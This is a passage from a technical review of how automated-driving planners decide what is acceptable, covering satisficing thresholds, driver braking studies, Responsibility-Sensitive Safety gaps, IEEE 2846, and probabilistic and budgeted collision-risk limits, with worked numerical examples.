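The acceptable set contains every action that passes this test. The undominated set contains every action that no other action dominates. Following is acceptable but dominated, because the wide pass has more benefit at the same cost. Stopping on the shoulder is undominated, because every other action has a higher cost, but it is unacceptable because the car makes no progress. Goodrich, Stirling and Frost call actions in both sets "strongly satisficing". At b = 1, these are dropping back and the wide pass.

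Goodrich and colleagues describe three ways of picking one action from the overlap. The planner can take the action with the largest value of benefit − b × cost, the one with the highest benefit, or the one with the lowest cost. At b = 0.5, the first gives the wide pass, the second the close pass and the third dropping back. At b = 1, the highest-benefit choice changes to the wide pass. They also allow the system to choose randomly among acceptable actions, or to try one it hasn't used before. They suggest that some of the variation in human driving comes from people having several acceptable options, rather than from error.

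A planner that picks the action with the largest value of benefit − b × cost behaves almost exactly like an ordinary optimiser. If any action is acceptable, the top-scoring one is too, so the acceptance test changes the outcome only when every action fails. Goodrich and colleagues say the decision maker must then lower b or find a new action. Lowering b in traffic means tolerating more danger for the same benefit. An emergency stop is the obvious alternative, but if benefit measures only progress, a stop has a benefit of 0 and always fails. The designer therefore has to count safety as a benefit or exempt stopping from the acceptance test.

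### Predicting when drivers brake

Goodrich, Boer and Inoue (1998), in *Brake Initiation and Braking Dynamics*, used the rule to predict when a driver using cruise control would brake. Ten people steered along a simulated motorway while cruise control held their speed at about 20 metres per second. At intervals another vehicle overtook and cut in 0.5, 1.25 or 2 seconds ahead, at one of four relative speeds.

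The researchers described each situation with two numbers:

time headway = gap ÷ own speed

inverse time-to-contact = closing speed ÷ gap

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 25 metres behind one travelling at 15, has a headway of 1.25 seconds. At those speeds it would hit the other car in 5 seconds, so its inverse time-to-contact is 0.2 per second. When the two cars travel at the same speed, the inverse time-to-contact is zero.

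The action to accept or reject was continuing without braking. For its benefit score, the researchers took samples in which drivers were content not to brake, and calculated the share that had a higher inverse time-to-contact than the current situation. For its cost score, they took the moments when drivers began to brake, and calculated the share that had a longer headway than the current situation. Closing fast on the car ahead therefore lowers the benefit score, and a short headway raises the cost score. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each score.

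Suppose 30 per cent of the non-braking samples had a higher inverse time-to-contact, and 80 per cent of the braking samples had a longer headway. Carrying on then has a benefit of 0.30 and a cost of 0.80. If b is 0.20, the benefit must be at least 0.16 (0.20 × 0.80), so the rule predicts that the driver will carry on. If b is 0.53, the benefit must be at least 0.424 (0.53 × 0.80), so the rule predicts braking.

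The researchers chose 0.20 because it gave the fewest errors overall, and 0.53 to balance the different kinds of error:

| Share of samples | b = 0.20 | b = 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| False braking | 1.95% | 8.37% |
| Missed braking | 8.09% | 4.88% |
| All errors | 10.04% | 13.25% |

False braking means that the rule called for braking when the driver didn't brake, and missed braking means that the driver braked when the rule didn't call for it. The two figures add up to the total, so they are shares of all samples, although the formulas in the research report define false braking as a share of the non-braking samples and missed braking as a share of the braking samples. The rule therefore missed a larger share of actual braking than the table seems to show. If a third of the samples involved braking, for example, the rule missed about 24 per cent of those braking samples at b = 0.20 and 15 per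 cent at b = 0.53.

Raising b from 0.20 to 0.53 added 6.42 percentage points of false braking and removed 3.21 points of missed braking, or two extra false alarms for every miss avoided. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. A miss that leads to a crash probably is, but a miss here means only that the driver braked when the rule didn't call for it. The best value of b also varied from driver to driver.

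The team then tested the rule with two professional drivers on a closed track. Each driver followed another car at a set speed until a chime sounded, then had to settle at a natural distance, as if that car had just cut in. In fifty trials, the rule gave one false alarm and missed no instances of braking.

That is a much better result than in the simulator, but it is weak evidence that the rule can predict braking. The researchers calculated new score curves from the track data and chose the b that best fitted the same data. The drivers also knew that the chime called for a response. Even a rule that missed 6 per cent of braking decisions would have no misses in fifty about one time in twenty. The best b on the track was 0.21, close to the simulator's 0.20, but the similarity means little because b multiplies a cost score that the team had recalculated.

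### Cruise control and lane warnings

Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, applied the results to adaptive cruise control, which maintains a chosen speed and gap to the car ahead. They argued that the system should reach its limits at about the point where drivers would naturally brake. A system that reaches its limits sooner isn't much use, while one that also does some of the hard braking removes the driver's usual cue for stepping in, because drivers have no experience of where the system's abilities end. They cited a simulator study of a system that could do some braking. Its users expected too much of it, and most waited for a warning before intervening. Some crashed, and reduced alertness didn't explain the crashes.

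They also argued that the system should brake the way people do. The two drivers on the track first stopped closing on the car ahead, then eased back to a preferred headway, which averaged 1.47 seconds for one and 2.01 for the other, whatever the speed. A test driver rejected an automatic controller that braked hard when the closing speed was low and the car was in no great danger.

The advice about limits depends on an attentive driver who can take over. A robotaxi has to switch to another behaviour itself when a manoeuvre fails the acceptance test, so its designer has less reason to set the limit where a person would brake.

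*Designing Human-Centered Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2000) uses the same rule to decide when a car should warn a driver who is drifting out of lane and when it should steer back by itself. The rule compares the likely gain in safety with the intrusion on the driver, and the car should intervene only when the gain justifies the intrusion.

If τ is the number of seconds before the car crosses the line, the system should warn when

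τ × e^(−τ/4) ≥ b × k × τ² × F(τ)

The left side is the benefit. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to react but is less likely to be relevant, so the benefit peaks at 4 seconds. On the right side, k sets the penalty for a warning relative to other actions, and F(τ) is the chance of a false alarm, which rises with τ. When both sides are divided by τ, the left side falls as τ grows and the right side rises, so they meet at a single point, where warnings should begin. Raising b moves that point closer to the line. For automatic steering, the benefit peaks at 2 seconds, which gives the driver a chance to respond to the warning first.

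The lane system's scores are based on published reaction times and a simulated driver, whereas the braking scores are based on observations of when people braked. Goodrich and Boer left tests with real drivers for later.

### What the rule offers and where it fails

The rule's main practical advantage is that it needs only local information. A planner can judge an action from a model of the next few seconds, without modelling the whole journey. It can also keep checking its current behaviour and search for another only when that behaviour fails.

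Judging each manoeuvre on its own merits also makes the car steadier. Suppose two manoeuvres score 0.50 and 0.51, and sensor noise keeps changing which is ahead. A simple optimiser might switch between them several times a second, while a planner using this rule would stay with the one it had started. A penalty for switching can make an optimiser just as steady, but the designer then has to choose another weight.

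The drawback is that an acceptable action can continue long after a better one becomes available. In the example above, the car could follow the slower one for miles, even though the wide pass is better. Goodrich and colleagues accept this, writing that "satisficing is mandatory and domination is discretionary". They propose that the decision maker look for a better action when time and attention allow. That is reasonable for a driver with limited attention, but not for a planner that has already scored the wide pass.

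The rule also sets no upper limit on cost. At b = 0.5 it accepts the close pass, the most dangerous option in the table, because its benefit is so high. A designer needs a separate limit to rule out some risks regardless of benefit.

A threshold learned from drivers also reflects their habits. The braking study counted whatever the driver did as correct. If drivers routinely tolerate a headway of half a second, the cost score will understate how much of a problem that headway is. Raising b makes the system more cautious overall, but it doesn't show which of the drivers' habits were dangerous.

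### Do people drive by thresholds?

Goodrich and colleagues meant their rule to describe people as well as machines, and other researchers have also modelled drivers as satisficers. The psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers act only when the risk they perceive passes a personal threshold, rather than aiming for a particular level of risk. Summala later extended the idea in *Towards understanding driving behaviour and safety efforts* to several things that drivers keep within a comfort zone, including safety margins, progress, rule-following and the pleasure of driving. His 2007 chapter, *Towards understanding motivational and emotional factors in driver behaviour*, is subtitled "comfort through satisficing".

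The comfort zone can change with circumstances. Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015) found that hurried drivers consistently accepted shorter time gaps and took bends harder. They proposed two limits. Drivers won't cross the first without an extra motive, such as being late, and won't willingly cross the second, more extreme limit even with one. A designer who copies a human threshold therefore has to decide whether to copy drivers in a hurry.

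Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the threshold idea into a working model. They divide the road scene into a grid, and give each point a cost according to how dangerous it would be to end up there. They multiply it by the driver's belief that the car might end up there, and add up the results:

perceived risk = sum over all points of (cost × belief)

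The belief is highest near the car and fades along its predicted path. At a distance s along the path, its height is

p × (s − v × t)²

where v is the speed, t is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and p is a constant. The field ends where s = v × t, so doubling the speed doubles its length and makes it four times as high at the car. The simulated driver tries to reach a desired speed while keeping perceived risk below a threshold.

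The model's parameters came from one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and ten times fast. The model's behaviour was then compared with published findings on seven kinds of situation, including bends, parked cars and overtaking. It reproduced several familiar trends, such as driving faster and wandering more from side to side on wider lanes.

These matches show that a threshold can produce human-like driving, but they don't show that people use one. An optimiser that weighed speed against risk would also slow down in a narrow lane. Kolekar and colleagues argue that wandering within the lane is a sign of satisficing, because a driver who aimed for a constant level of risk would follow a fixed line. But a driver who minimised risk plus the effort of steering might also leave small drifts uncorrected.

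Other researchers have used thresholds to explain when drivers change their plans. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* draws on Simon and proposes that drivers rethink only when the current plan no longer feels safe enough. In a test of that approach, *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), each simulated driver has two risk thresholds. The driver makes a new plan when risk rises above the upper threshold, or when it stays below the lower one for long enough, which lets the driver return to normal after a conflict. Nine pairs of human drivers collided in 28 of 990 trials, and the simulated drivers collided in 29 of 990. The close match is encouraging, but the researchers had fitted the thresholds to the same people's driving.

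More recent work suggests that the boundary may be gradual. In *Latent Class Logit Kernel Framework for Surrogate Safety* (2025), the chance of defensive driving falls along a smooth curve as a situation becomes less threatening. The curve has a crossover point, where defensive and neutral behaviour are equally likely, and a comfort zone, where it is almost flat. Both are useful reference points, but a smooth curve has no single place where acceptable driving ends. Drivers may also differ widely. In simulations for *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025), a risk-averse driver began to adapt over a much larger range of speeds and gaps than a risk-taking one.

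Measuring perceived risk is also difficult. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched videos of an automated car on a motorway. They used these ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, then trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' movements. The network's predictions depended more on signs of conflict with other vehicles while risk was rising, and more on signs of stability while it was falling. A formula with fixed weights for each cue could therefore mispredict when perceived risk reaches a driver's threshold. However, people watching videos may not judge risk as they would on the road.

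Perceived risk can also differ from real danger. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), drivers overestimate the risk from vehicles on a collision course and underestimate it from vehicles in adjacent lanes. An automated car that copied their risk threshold could feel natural to passengers while leaving too little room at the sides.

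Evidence accumulation is a rival explanation of when drivers act. *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (Svard and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which noisy evidence of danger builds up over time until the driver brakes. Suppose a driver brakes once the danger signal, multiplied by how long it lasts in seconds, reaches 0.2. A signal of 0.4 triggers braking after half a second and a signal of 0.1 after two seconds. If the driver braked only when the signal itself reached 0.2, the weaker signal would never trigger braking. This kind of model still has a threshold, but it applies to the accumulated evidence. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) covers this family of models, which researchers have also applied to pedestrians crossing the road and to drivers taking over from automation.

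Another rival is active inference, in which a driver chooses actions expected to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a model that researchers adjusted by hand to match how people responded to a vehicle braking ahead and to an oncoming vehicle entering their lane. They then tested it with the same settings in a third situation, in which another vehicle pulled out at a junction without giving way. This is a harder test than the one in the Nissan track study, where the researchers chose b using the same trials they scored. Among the threshold models, Kolekar and colleagues' comes closest to passing such a test, because they set it up with one volunteer and compared it with other people's driving.

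## Fixed limits on distance and on the probability of collision

A designer who doesn't want to copy human drivers' habits can calculate a distance limit from the physics of braking, or cap the estimated probability of a collision. The planner can then satisfice or optimise among the actions that stay within that limit.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, start from the fact that no car can avoid every possible crash. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway, for example, can't stop them all from driving into it. They propose a more modest goal, which is that the car should never cause a crash and should be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS),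 is a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

For the first rule, the researchers calculate the shortest gap that is safe in a defined worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. The rear car speeds up throughout its response time, then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The gap must be at least

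v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is its highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most b₂. If the total is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The response time is 0.5 seconds and the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at a minimum of 4 metres per second squared, and the front car at a maximum of 8 metres per second squared.

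| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ρ | The rear car's travel at its current speed before it responds | 10 m |
| ½aρ² | The extra distance if it is accelerating | 0.25 m |
| (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ | Its braking distance, now from 21 metres per second | 55.1 m |
| − v₂² / 2b₂ | The front car's braking distance | −25 m |
| Total | The required gap | 40.4 m |

In the worst case, the rear car stops just as it reaches the front car's bumper, so a gap one metre shorter would cause a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the model is collision-free and optimal along the direction of travel.

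Under RSS, a gap that is too small makes the situation dangerous and requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that it must brake at b₁ or more until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is too small.

This can be proved to prevent rear-end collisions. Before the cars can touch, the gap must shrink to the distance the rear car needs in the worst case. The proper response starts at that moment, which is early enough to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies the next time it shrinks to that distance. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b₂ and never rolls backwards.

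RSS also has a minimum sideways gap. Suppose two cars are side by side, and each could accelerate sideways at 1 metre per second squared during the half-second response time and would then brake at the same rate. Each could drift 0.25 metres towards the other, so they need half a metre between them plus a small margin. A situation is dangerous only if the gaps along the road and across it are both too small, and the proper response depends on which became too small last. If a car swerves into the lane just ahead of another, the sideways gap became too small last, so the swerving car must stop moving sideways. If it doesn't, the fifth rule requires the other car to brake or steer away, provided it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else.

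A car calculates its response to every other vehicle separately and applies the strictest of the resulting limits on its acceleration. This keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic, but responses can conflict where routes cross, so RSS needs further rules for those places.

The limit applies only to crashes that the car causes. Suppose a car that obeys RSS brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and a driver 20 metres behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 6. That driver needs a gap of 28 metres to avoid a crash, so hits the car. Under RSS the driver behind is responsible, even if the car could have braked more gently. A company that judged its cars only by RSS would therefore miss some crashes that its passengers would care about.

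### How the assumptions set the level of safety

If the designer assumes that the rear car always brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, instead of 4, the required gap falls from 40.4 metres to 22. The same formula and proof apply to both gaps. Other assumptions matter as much. In the table below, both cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the last column shows how many five-metre cars one lane could carry if they all kept exactly the required gap.

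| Braking behind (at least) | Braking ahead (at most) | Response time | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 s | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 s | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 s | 45.4 m | 1,430 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 s | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 4 | No limit | 0.5 s | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

If the car keeps the 22-metre gap but can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 metres per second in the worst case. If it assumes no limit on the front car's braking, it has to treat every car ahead as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice of limits as a trade-off between usefulness and soundness, meaning how rarely the assumptions fail. They want regulators to set the parameter values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance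 between safety and usefulness".

At this speed, the two professional drivers in the Nissan track study would have preferred gaps of about 29 and 40 metres. The 40-metre gap would suit the more cautious driver, and the 22-metre gap is shorter than either would choose. A shorter gap may be justifiable for an automated car because it responds faster than a person, but the car can't brake harder than its tyres allow.

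The right values also change with the road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that safe following distances differ so much between an icy hill and flat, dry pavement that few people would want to use a car that kept one worst-case distance everywhere. Suppose that on snow the rear car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, while the front car, with better tyres, manages 3. The required gap is then 54 metres. A rear car that kept the dry-road gap of 40 metres would, in the worst case, hit the car in front at about 7 metres per second. The paper proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and proof.

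Matching the parameters to average human driving doesn't solve the problem either. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews studies that calibrated RSS on recordings of ordinary driving, and concludes that such values may be too lax in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. Adjusting the values to the conditions is better, but the car then has to recognise those conditions. It also has to detect the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that otherwise nothing can guarantee that the car will obey the first rule.

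The boundary between safe and dangerous is also abrupt. Once the response time is over, a gap 10 centimetres too short requires the same minimum braking as one 10 metres too short. To spare its passengers hard braking, a car has to keep a longer gap than the required one, which is already cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on the vehicles' physical limits. It argues that caution is desirable on the road but hinders testers looking for situations that are dangerous yet survivable.

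### IEEE 2846 names the assumptions but not the numbers

The engineering body IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that models like RSS make about other road users. Jack Weast, who chaired the working group, says in Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars* that its members "had to get rid of the idea of perfect safety". He says perfect safety would limit automated cars to 5 miles an hour or less, or keep them off the road. About 30 organisations took part, each with one vote. Weast describes the standard as a minimum bar.

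The standard lists common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and specifies which properties of other road users a safety model must take into account in each. Slides that IEEE's working group prepared shortly before publication represent these properties with symbols. When one vehicle follows another, for example, the model must assume that the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than some maximum, β_max, for which the slides give no value. One company could choose 6 metres per second squared and another 10. With the other values from the first example, their cars would keep gaps of 32 and 45 metres.

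The slides define a behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition sets an acceptance threshold without giving a number, and the evidence allows a wide range of choices. A review of published measurements for the working group includes average pedestrian speeds of about 1.5 metres per second at crossings, a jaywalker at 4.6, and a running speed of 12.4, which is about the peak of a world-record sprint. At these speeds, someone standing 5 metres from the car's path could reach it in 3.3, 1.1 or 0.4 seconds. A planner that assumed the shortest time would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it.

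Regulators had fixed a few values by then. The slides cite a German rule that lets an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. They also cite a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, which counts any braking demand above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre. The slides claim that only IEEE 2846 provides a framework for acceptable risk, but note that it sets no pass or fail criteria. A regulator could use it to ask every company the same questions, but would still have to decide which answers were acceptable.

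According to IEEE's working-group page, the standard leaves out perception and prediction errors and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. Two later documents fill some of the gaps. IEEE 3321, from 2024, gives guidance on how to find and check values, and a 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user.

### Limiting the probability of a collision

Physical limits treat everything within the assumed worst case as possible and everything outside it as impossible. Probabilistic limits allow dangerous outcomes if they are unlikely enough.

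Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, set a limit on the probability of collision using model checking, a method for calculating whether a system satisfies a formal rule. For example, the car might be required to satisfy the rule "never collide" with a probability of at least 0.99. Their software describes each situation by the positions, speeds and routes of the car and the people around it. For every action in every situation, it calculates the highest achievable probability of satisfying the rule.

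In their driving test, the rule was to complete a left turn without a collision. The software gives a score of 1 to situations in which the car has finished the turn, and 0 to all others. It then repeatedly updates each action's score to the average score of the situations that might follow, assuming that the car takes the best action in each of them. The scores settle at the probability of completing the turn safely. An action is acceptable if

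highest probability of satisfying the rule after this action > λ

where λ is the threshold. If braking scores 0.99999, holding speed 0.99995 and accelerating 0.9997, a λ of 0.9999 rules out accelerating.

An agent then practises the turn by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. It may choose only acceptable actions. If no action is acceptable, it takes the one most likely to satisfy the rule.

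Bouton and colleagues set λ at 0.9999 for the whole turn. The car could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. They compared four driving policies, each in 10,000 simulated turns at a junction without traffic lights. One picked acceptable actions at random, one followed handwritten rules, one learned with a penalty for collisions but no limit, and one learned under the limit.

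| Driver | Pedestrian: collisions / steps | Car: collisions / steps | Both: collisions / steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice within the limit | 0% / 77.1 | 0% / 76.3 | 0% / 87.3 |
| Handwritten rules | 0.05% / 41.8 | 2.18% / 26.6 | 3.62% / 42.1 |
| Learned, no limit | 0.63% / 22.7 | 0.20% / 14.8 | 0.96% / 22.2 |
| Learned within the limit | 0% / 17.2 | 0% / 22.4 | 0% / 28.5 |

The random driver is close to a pure satisficer, because it takes any action within the limit. It had no collisions but needed three to four and a half times as many steps as the driver that optimised within the limit. The limit was therefore enough to prevent collisions, but nearly all the progress was due to optimisation. When another car was present, learning within the limit was slower than learning without one, by 28 per cent in the hardest case. With only a pedestrian present, it was both faster and safer.

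The unlimited learner shows why a designer might prefer a threshold to a weight. When Bouton and colleagues raised its collision penalty to 5 times the reward for finishing, the car never left its starting position. Of the penalties that let the car finish in a reasonable time, 1.5 gave the safest driving, but the car still didn't meet the safety target.

These results depend on the model of traffic. The simulated pedestrian walks at about 1 metre per second, the other driver follows simple rules with some random variation, and the simulation always gives the car the route each of them will take. The calculation also grows quickly as road users are added. On the team's grid, the car and a pedestrian have about 30,000 joint situations, the two cars about 160,000, and all three about 23 million. The team therefore calculated the limits for the pedestrian and the other car separately and allowed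 only actions that met both sets of limits, which gives the car two allowances for risk instead of one.

### How small risks add up

A limit on probability means little until the designer says what period it covers. Suppose a planner takes a one-in-a-million chance of a collision at every decision, and makes ten independent decisions a second. In an hour it makes 36,000, and the chance of at least one collision is

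1 − (1 − 0.000001)^36,000 ≈ 3.5 per cent

If a planner makes ten decisions a second and each carries a one-in-a-million chance of collision, the car would collide about once every 28 hours of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the chance of a fatal crash with a human driver at about one in a million per hour. To keep collisions of every kind to that rate, the planner would need a limit of about one in 36 billion per decision. No test could measure a probability that small directly, so any estimate of it would depend almost entirely on the model used to calculate it.

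A real car's decisions aren't independent. If each plan covers the next three seconds and the car makes a new one every tenth of a second, the same danger can appear in 30 successive plans. An hour contains only 1,200 separate three-second periods, and a one-in-a-million risk in each adds up to about 0.12 per cent over the hour. Counting every plan as a separate risk gives a total about 30 times higher, so the designer has to know which calculation applies.

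If the Delft planner's predictions were accurate, a car that ran at its 5 per cent limit on the probability of collision in 14 separate manoeuvres would be more likely than not to have a collision. Such a limit can serve as a backstop against reckless plans only if the car almost always stays far below it.

Bouton and colleagues' limit covers a whole turn, which avoids part of this problem, but the car applies it afresh at every step. Suppose the car can twice make a quick move that carries a crash risk of 0.9 in 10,000, and after each move could drive with no risk. Each time, the probability of finishing safely is 0.99991, which is above the threshold. A car that makes both moves runs a risk of 1.8 in 10,000, almost twice the allowance. The guarantee therefore doesn't transfer to the trained driver in general, although Bouton and colleagues write that it does. The car tests each action as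 if it will drive as safely as possible afterwards, but the trained driver goes as fast as the limit allows.

Bouton and colleagues' simulations couldn't have revealed an overrun of that size. A driver that collides on average in 3 of every 10,000 turns would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing 10,000 turns without a collision. They say that collisions might appear in a longer test.

### Why cars drive up to the limit

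An optimiser that maximises progress under a risk limit tends to use up the whole allowance, because the quicker options are usually the riskier ones. Suppose a car waiting to cross a road can choose from four gaps in the traffic:

| Gap | Collision risk per million | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.2 | 0 s |
| Medium | 0.5 | 2 s |
| Short | 0.9 | 3 s |
| Very short | 1.4 | 4 s |

The car takes the short gap if the limit is 1 per million and the very short one if it is 1.5. The designer may have meant the limit for rare cases, but it determines how the car drives every time. RSS has the same effect, because a car that tries to make as much progress as possible behind slower traffic will settle at the minimum gap of 40.4 metres, which then becomes its normal gap.

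A pure satisficer also does nothing to reduce risk below the limit. If it examines the gaps in random order, its average risk is 0.53 per million, which is lower than the optimiser's 0.9 only by chance. If it examines the quickest options first, it takes the short gap, as the optimiser does.

The remedy in both cases is to count risk below the limit too, as the Delft formula does. The planner then takes the medium gap if it treats each 0.1 per million of risk as equivalent to 0.3 seconds of delay, and waits for the long one if it treats the same risk as equivalent to a full second.

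Errors in the risk estimates make an optimiser less safe. Suppose the software occasionally underestimates the risk of a very short gap as 0.9 per million. Those gaps pass the test, and the optimiser picks them because they save the most time. The options it chooses will therefore tend to be riskier than estimated, so the designer has to set the limit below the tolerable risk.

### Budgeting risk over time

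One way to limit accumulated risk is to give the planner a risk allowance for each journey. The planner would subtract the risk of each manoeuvre and reject any manoeuvre whose risk exceeded what remained. In the example of the two quick moves, the first would leave only 0.1 in 10,000, so the planner would reject the second. An optimiser would still try to use the whole allowance, but it could use it where it saved the most time. However, a car that used up its allowance early might have no acceptable way to finish a difficult journey.

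Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, budget something different, the number of "bad steps" in a short moving window. Their controller starts with h, the distance by which the car exceeds a 3-metre separation from a pedestrian. At each step it calculates a safety margin:

r = rate of change of h + h

If the car is 10 metres beyond the minimum separation and closing at 8 metres per second, r is 2. At the same speed but 5 metres beyond, r is −3, so the car has to approach more slowly as it gets closer. A step is bad if r is below a chosen margin δ, which was 1 in the main test, and the budget allows at most one bad step in any five.

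The idea is that good steps build up a reserve that a bad step can draw on. In a window of five with one bad step, the car ends the window outside the minimum separation if the bad step's r is no lower than minus

δ × (μ + μ² + μ³ + μ⁴)

where μ is the share of a reserve that carries over from one step to the next. Chang and colleagues' settings give a value of 3.8. Four good steps each add at least 1, and one bad step can take away slightly less than 4, because older reserves have partly faded. This holds wherever in the window the bad step falls, as long as the car starts the window outside the minimum separation.

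The car can restore the budget, but not an allowance for collision probability. Keeping more distance for a few steps puts the car in a safer position, whereas a one-in-a-million chance of collision already taken still counts towards the journey's total. But the certificate assumes that the controller can always keep r above its lower bound. If the car is already too close to a pedestrian to stop, switching controllers won't help.

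In normal driving, a light safety filter adjusts the planned steering and speed, and may relax its safety condition in exchange for a penalty. When the budget of bad steps runs out, a stricter filter takes over. It samples many possible positions for the car and the pedestrian, and limits the average outcome in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Chang and colleagues tried two triggers for the switch. The first acts as soon as the number of bad steps reaches the budget, while the second also waits until the light filter fails to find a solution.

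The 1,500 simulations had one, two or three pedestrians. In the hardest 300, the car met three pedestrians and its estimate of each one's position could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. A run succeeded if the car stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian.

| Controller | Success | Closest distance | Distance off path | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light filter only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m | 22.4 ms |
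| Strict filter only | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m | 56.2 ms |
| Strict filter with some relaxation | 97% | 12.0 m | 4.3 m | 75.3 ms |
| Strict filter with adaptive confidence | 84% | 7.3 m | 5.0 m | 76.9 ms |
| Budget, switching when no solution is found | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m | 24.2 ms |
| Budget, switching on bad steps alone | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m | 25.7 ms |

The budgeted controllers kept most of the strict filter's safety with less than half its computing time, and returned more closely to their path. The strict filter's 98 per cent success rate means about 6 failures in 300 runs, compared with about 12 and 18 for the budgeted versions. The difference between 6 and 12 could be chance, but the difference between 6 and 18 probably isn't. The distance averages leave out failed runs, which favours the light filter most, because it failed in a third of its runs.

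Requiring a larger margin didn't make the car safer. When Chang and colleagues raised δ from 0.1 to 2, success fell from 98 to 96 per cent with the bad-step trigger and from 94 to 93 per cent with the other. The strict filter came on slightly more often, but the shortfall permitted at each bad step grows in proportion to δ, so it also became 20 times as large. A designer who tightens one number in a budget therefore has to check how the change affects the others.

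### Whose risk counts

A planner can keep its own passengers within a risk limit by moving danger onto someone else. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist and has three options, with these invented risks of serious injury per million manoeuvres:

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pass close | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
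| Pass wide | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

A limit of 1 for the passenger allows all three options. A limit of 1 for each person rules out the close pass, and a limit of 1 on the total also rules out the wide pass, so the car has to wait. A limit on the total gets stricter as more people are present, which may be right for preventing injuries but could bring a car to a standstill in a crowded street.

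Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested what happens when a planner takes other people's risk into account. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision, and argue that it can differ between the two parties because a crash hurts a cyclist more than the people in a car, and because a driver who hasn't seen the automated car in their blind spot is less able to predict what it will do.

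Their planner minimises a cost function that combines risk with deviation from the intended path and speed, instead of imposing a limit. The researchers compared three versions that differ in whose risk they count. The "egoistic" version counts only the risk to the automated car, the "altruistic" version only the risk to others, and the "collective" version the average of the two. They ran each version in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of an American motorway. For the altruistic and collective versions, they repeated every scenario with low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the automated car would do.

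Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version reduced the average risk cost to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The size of the benefit depended on how predictable the car was to others. In one merge, the car moved into a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its path, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't.

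The altruistic version had the highest total risk. At T-junctions it travelled a shorter distance than the egoistic version, averaging between 46.4 and 51.2 metres against 52.3. It also stayed slightly closer to other vehicles, with an average distance to the nearest one of 3.6 to 4.0 metres, compared with 4.1. Ignoring the car's own risk made driving worse overall and did not consistently protect others much better than the collective version did.

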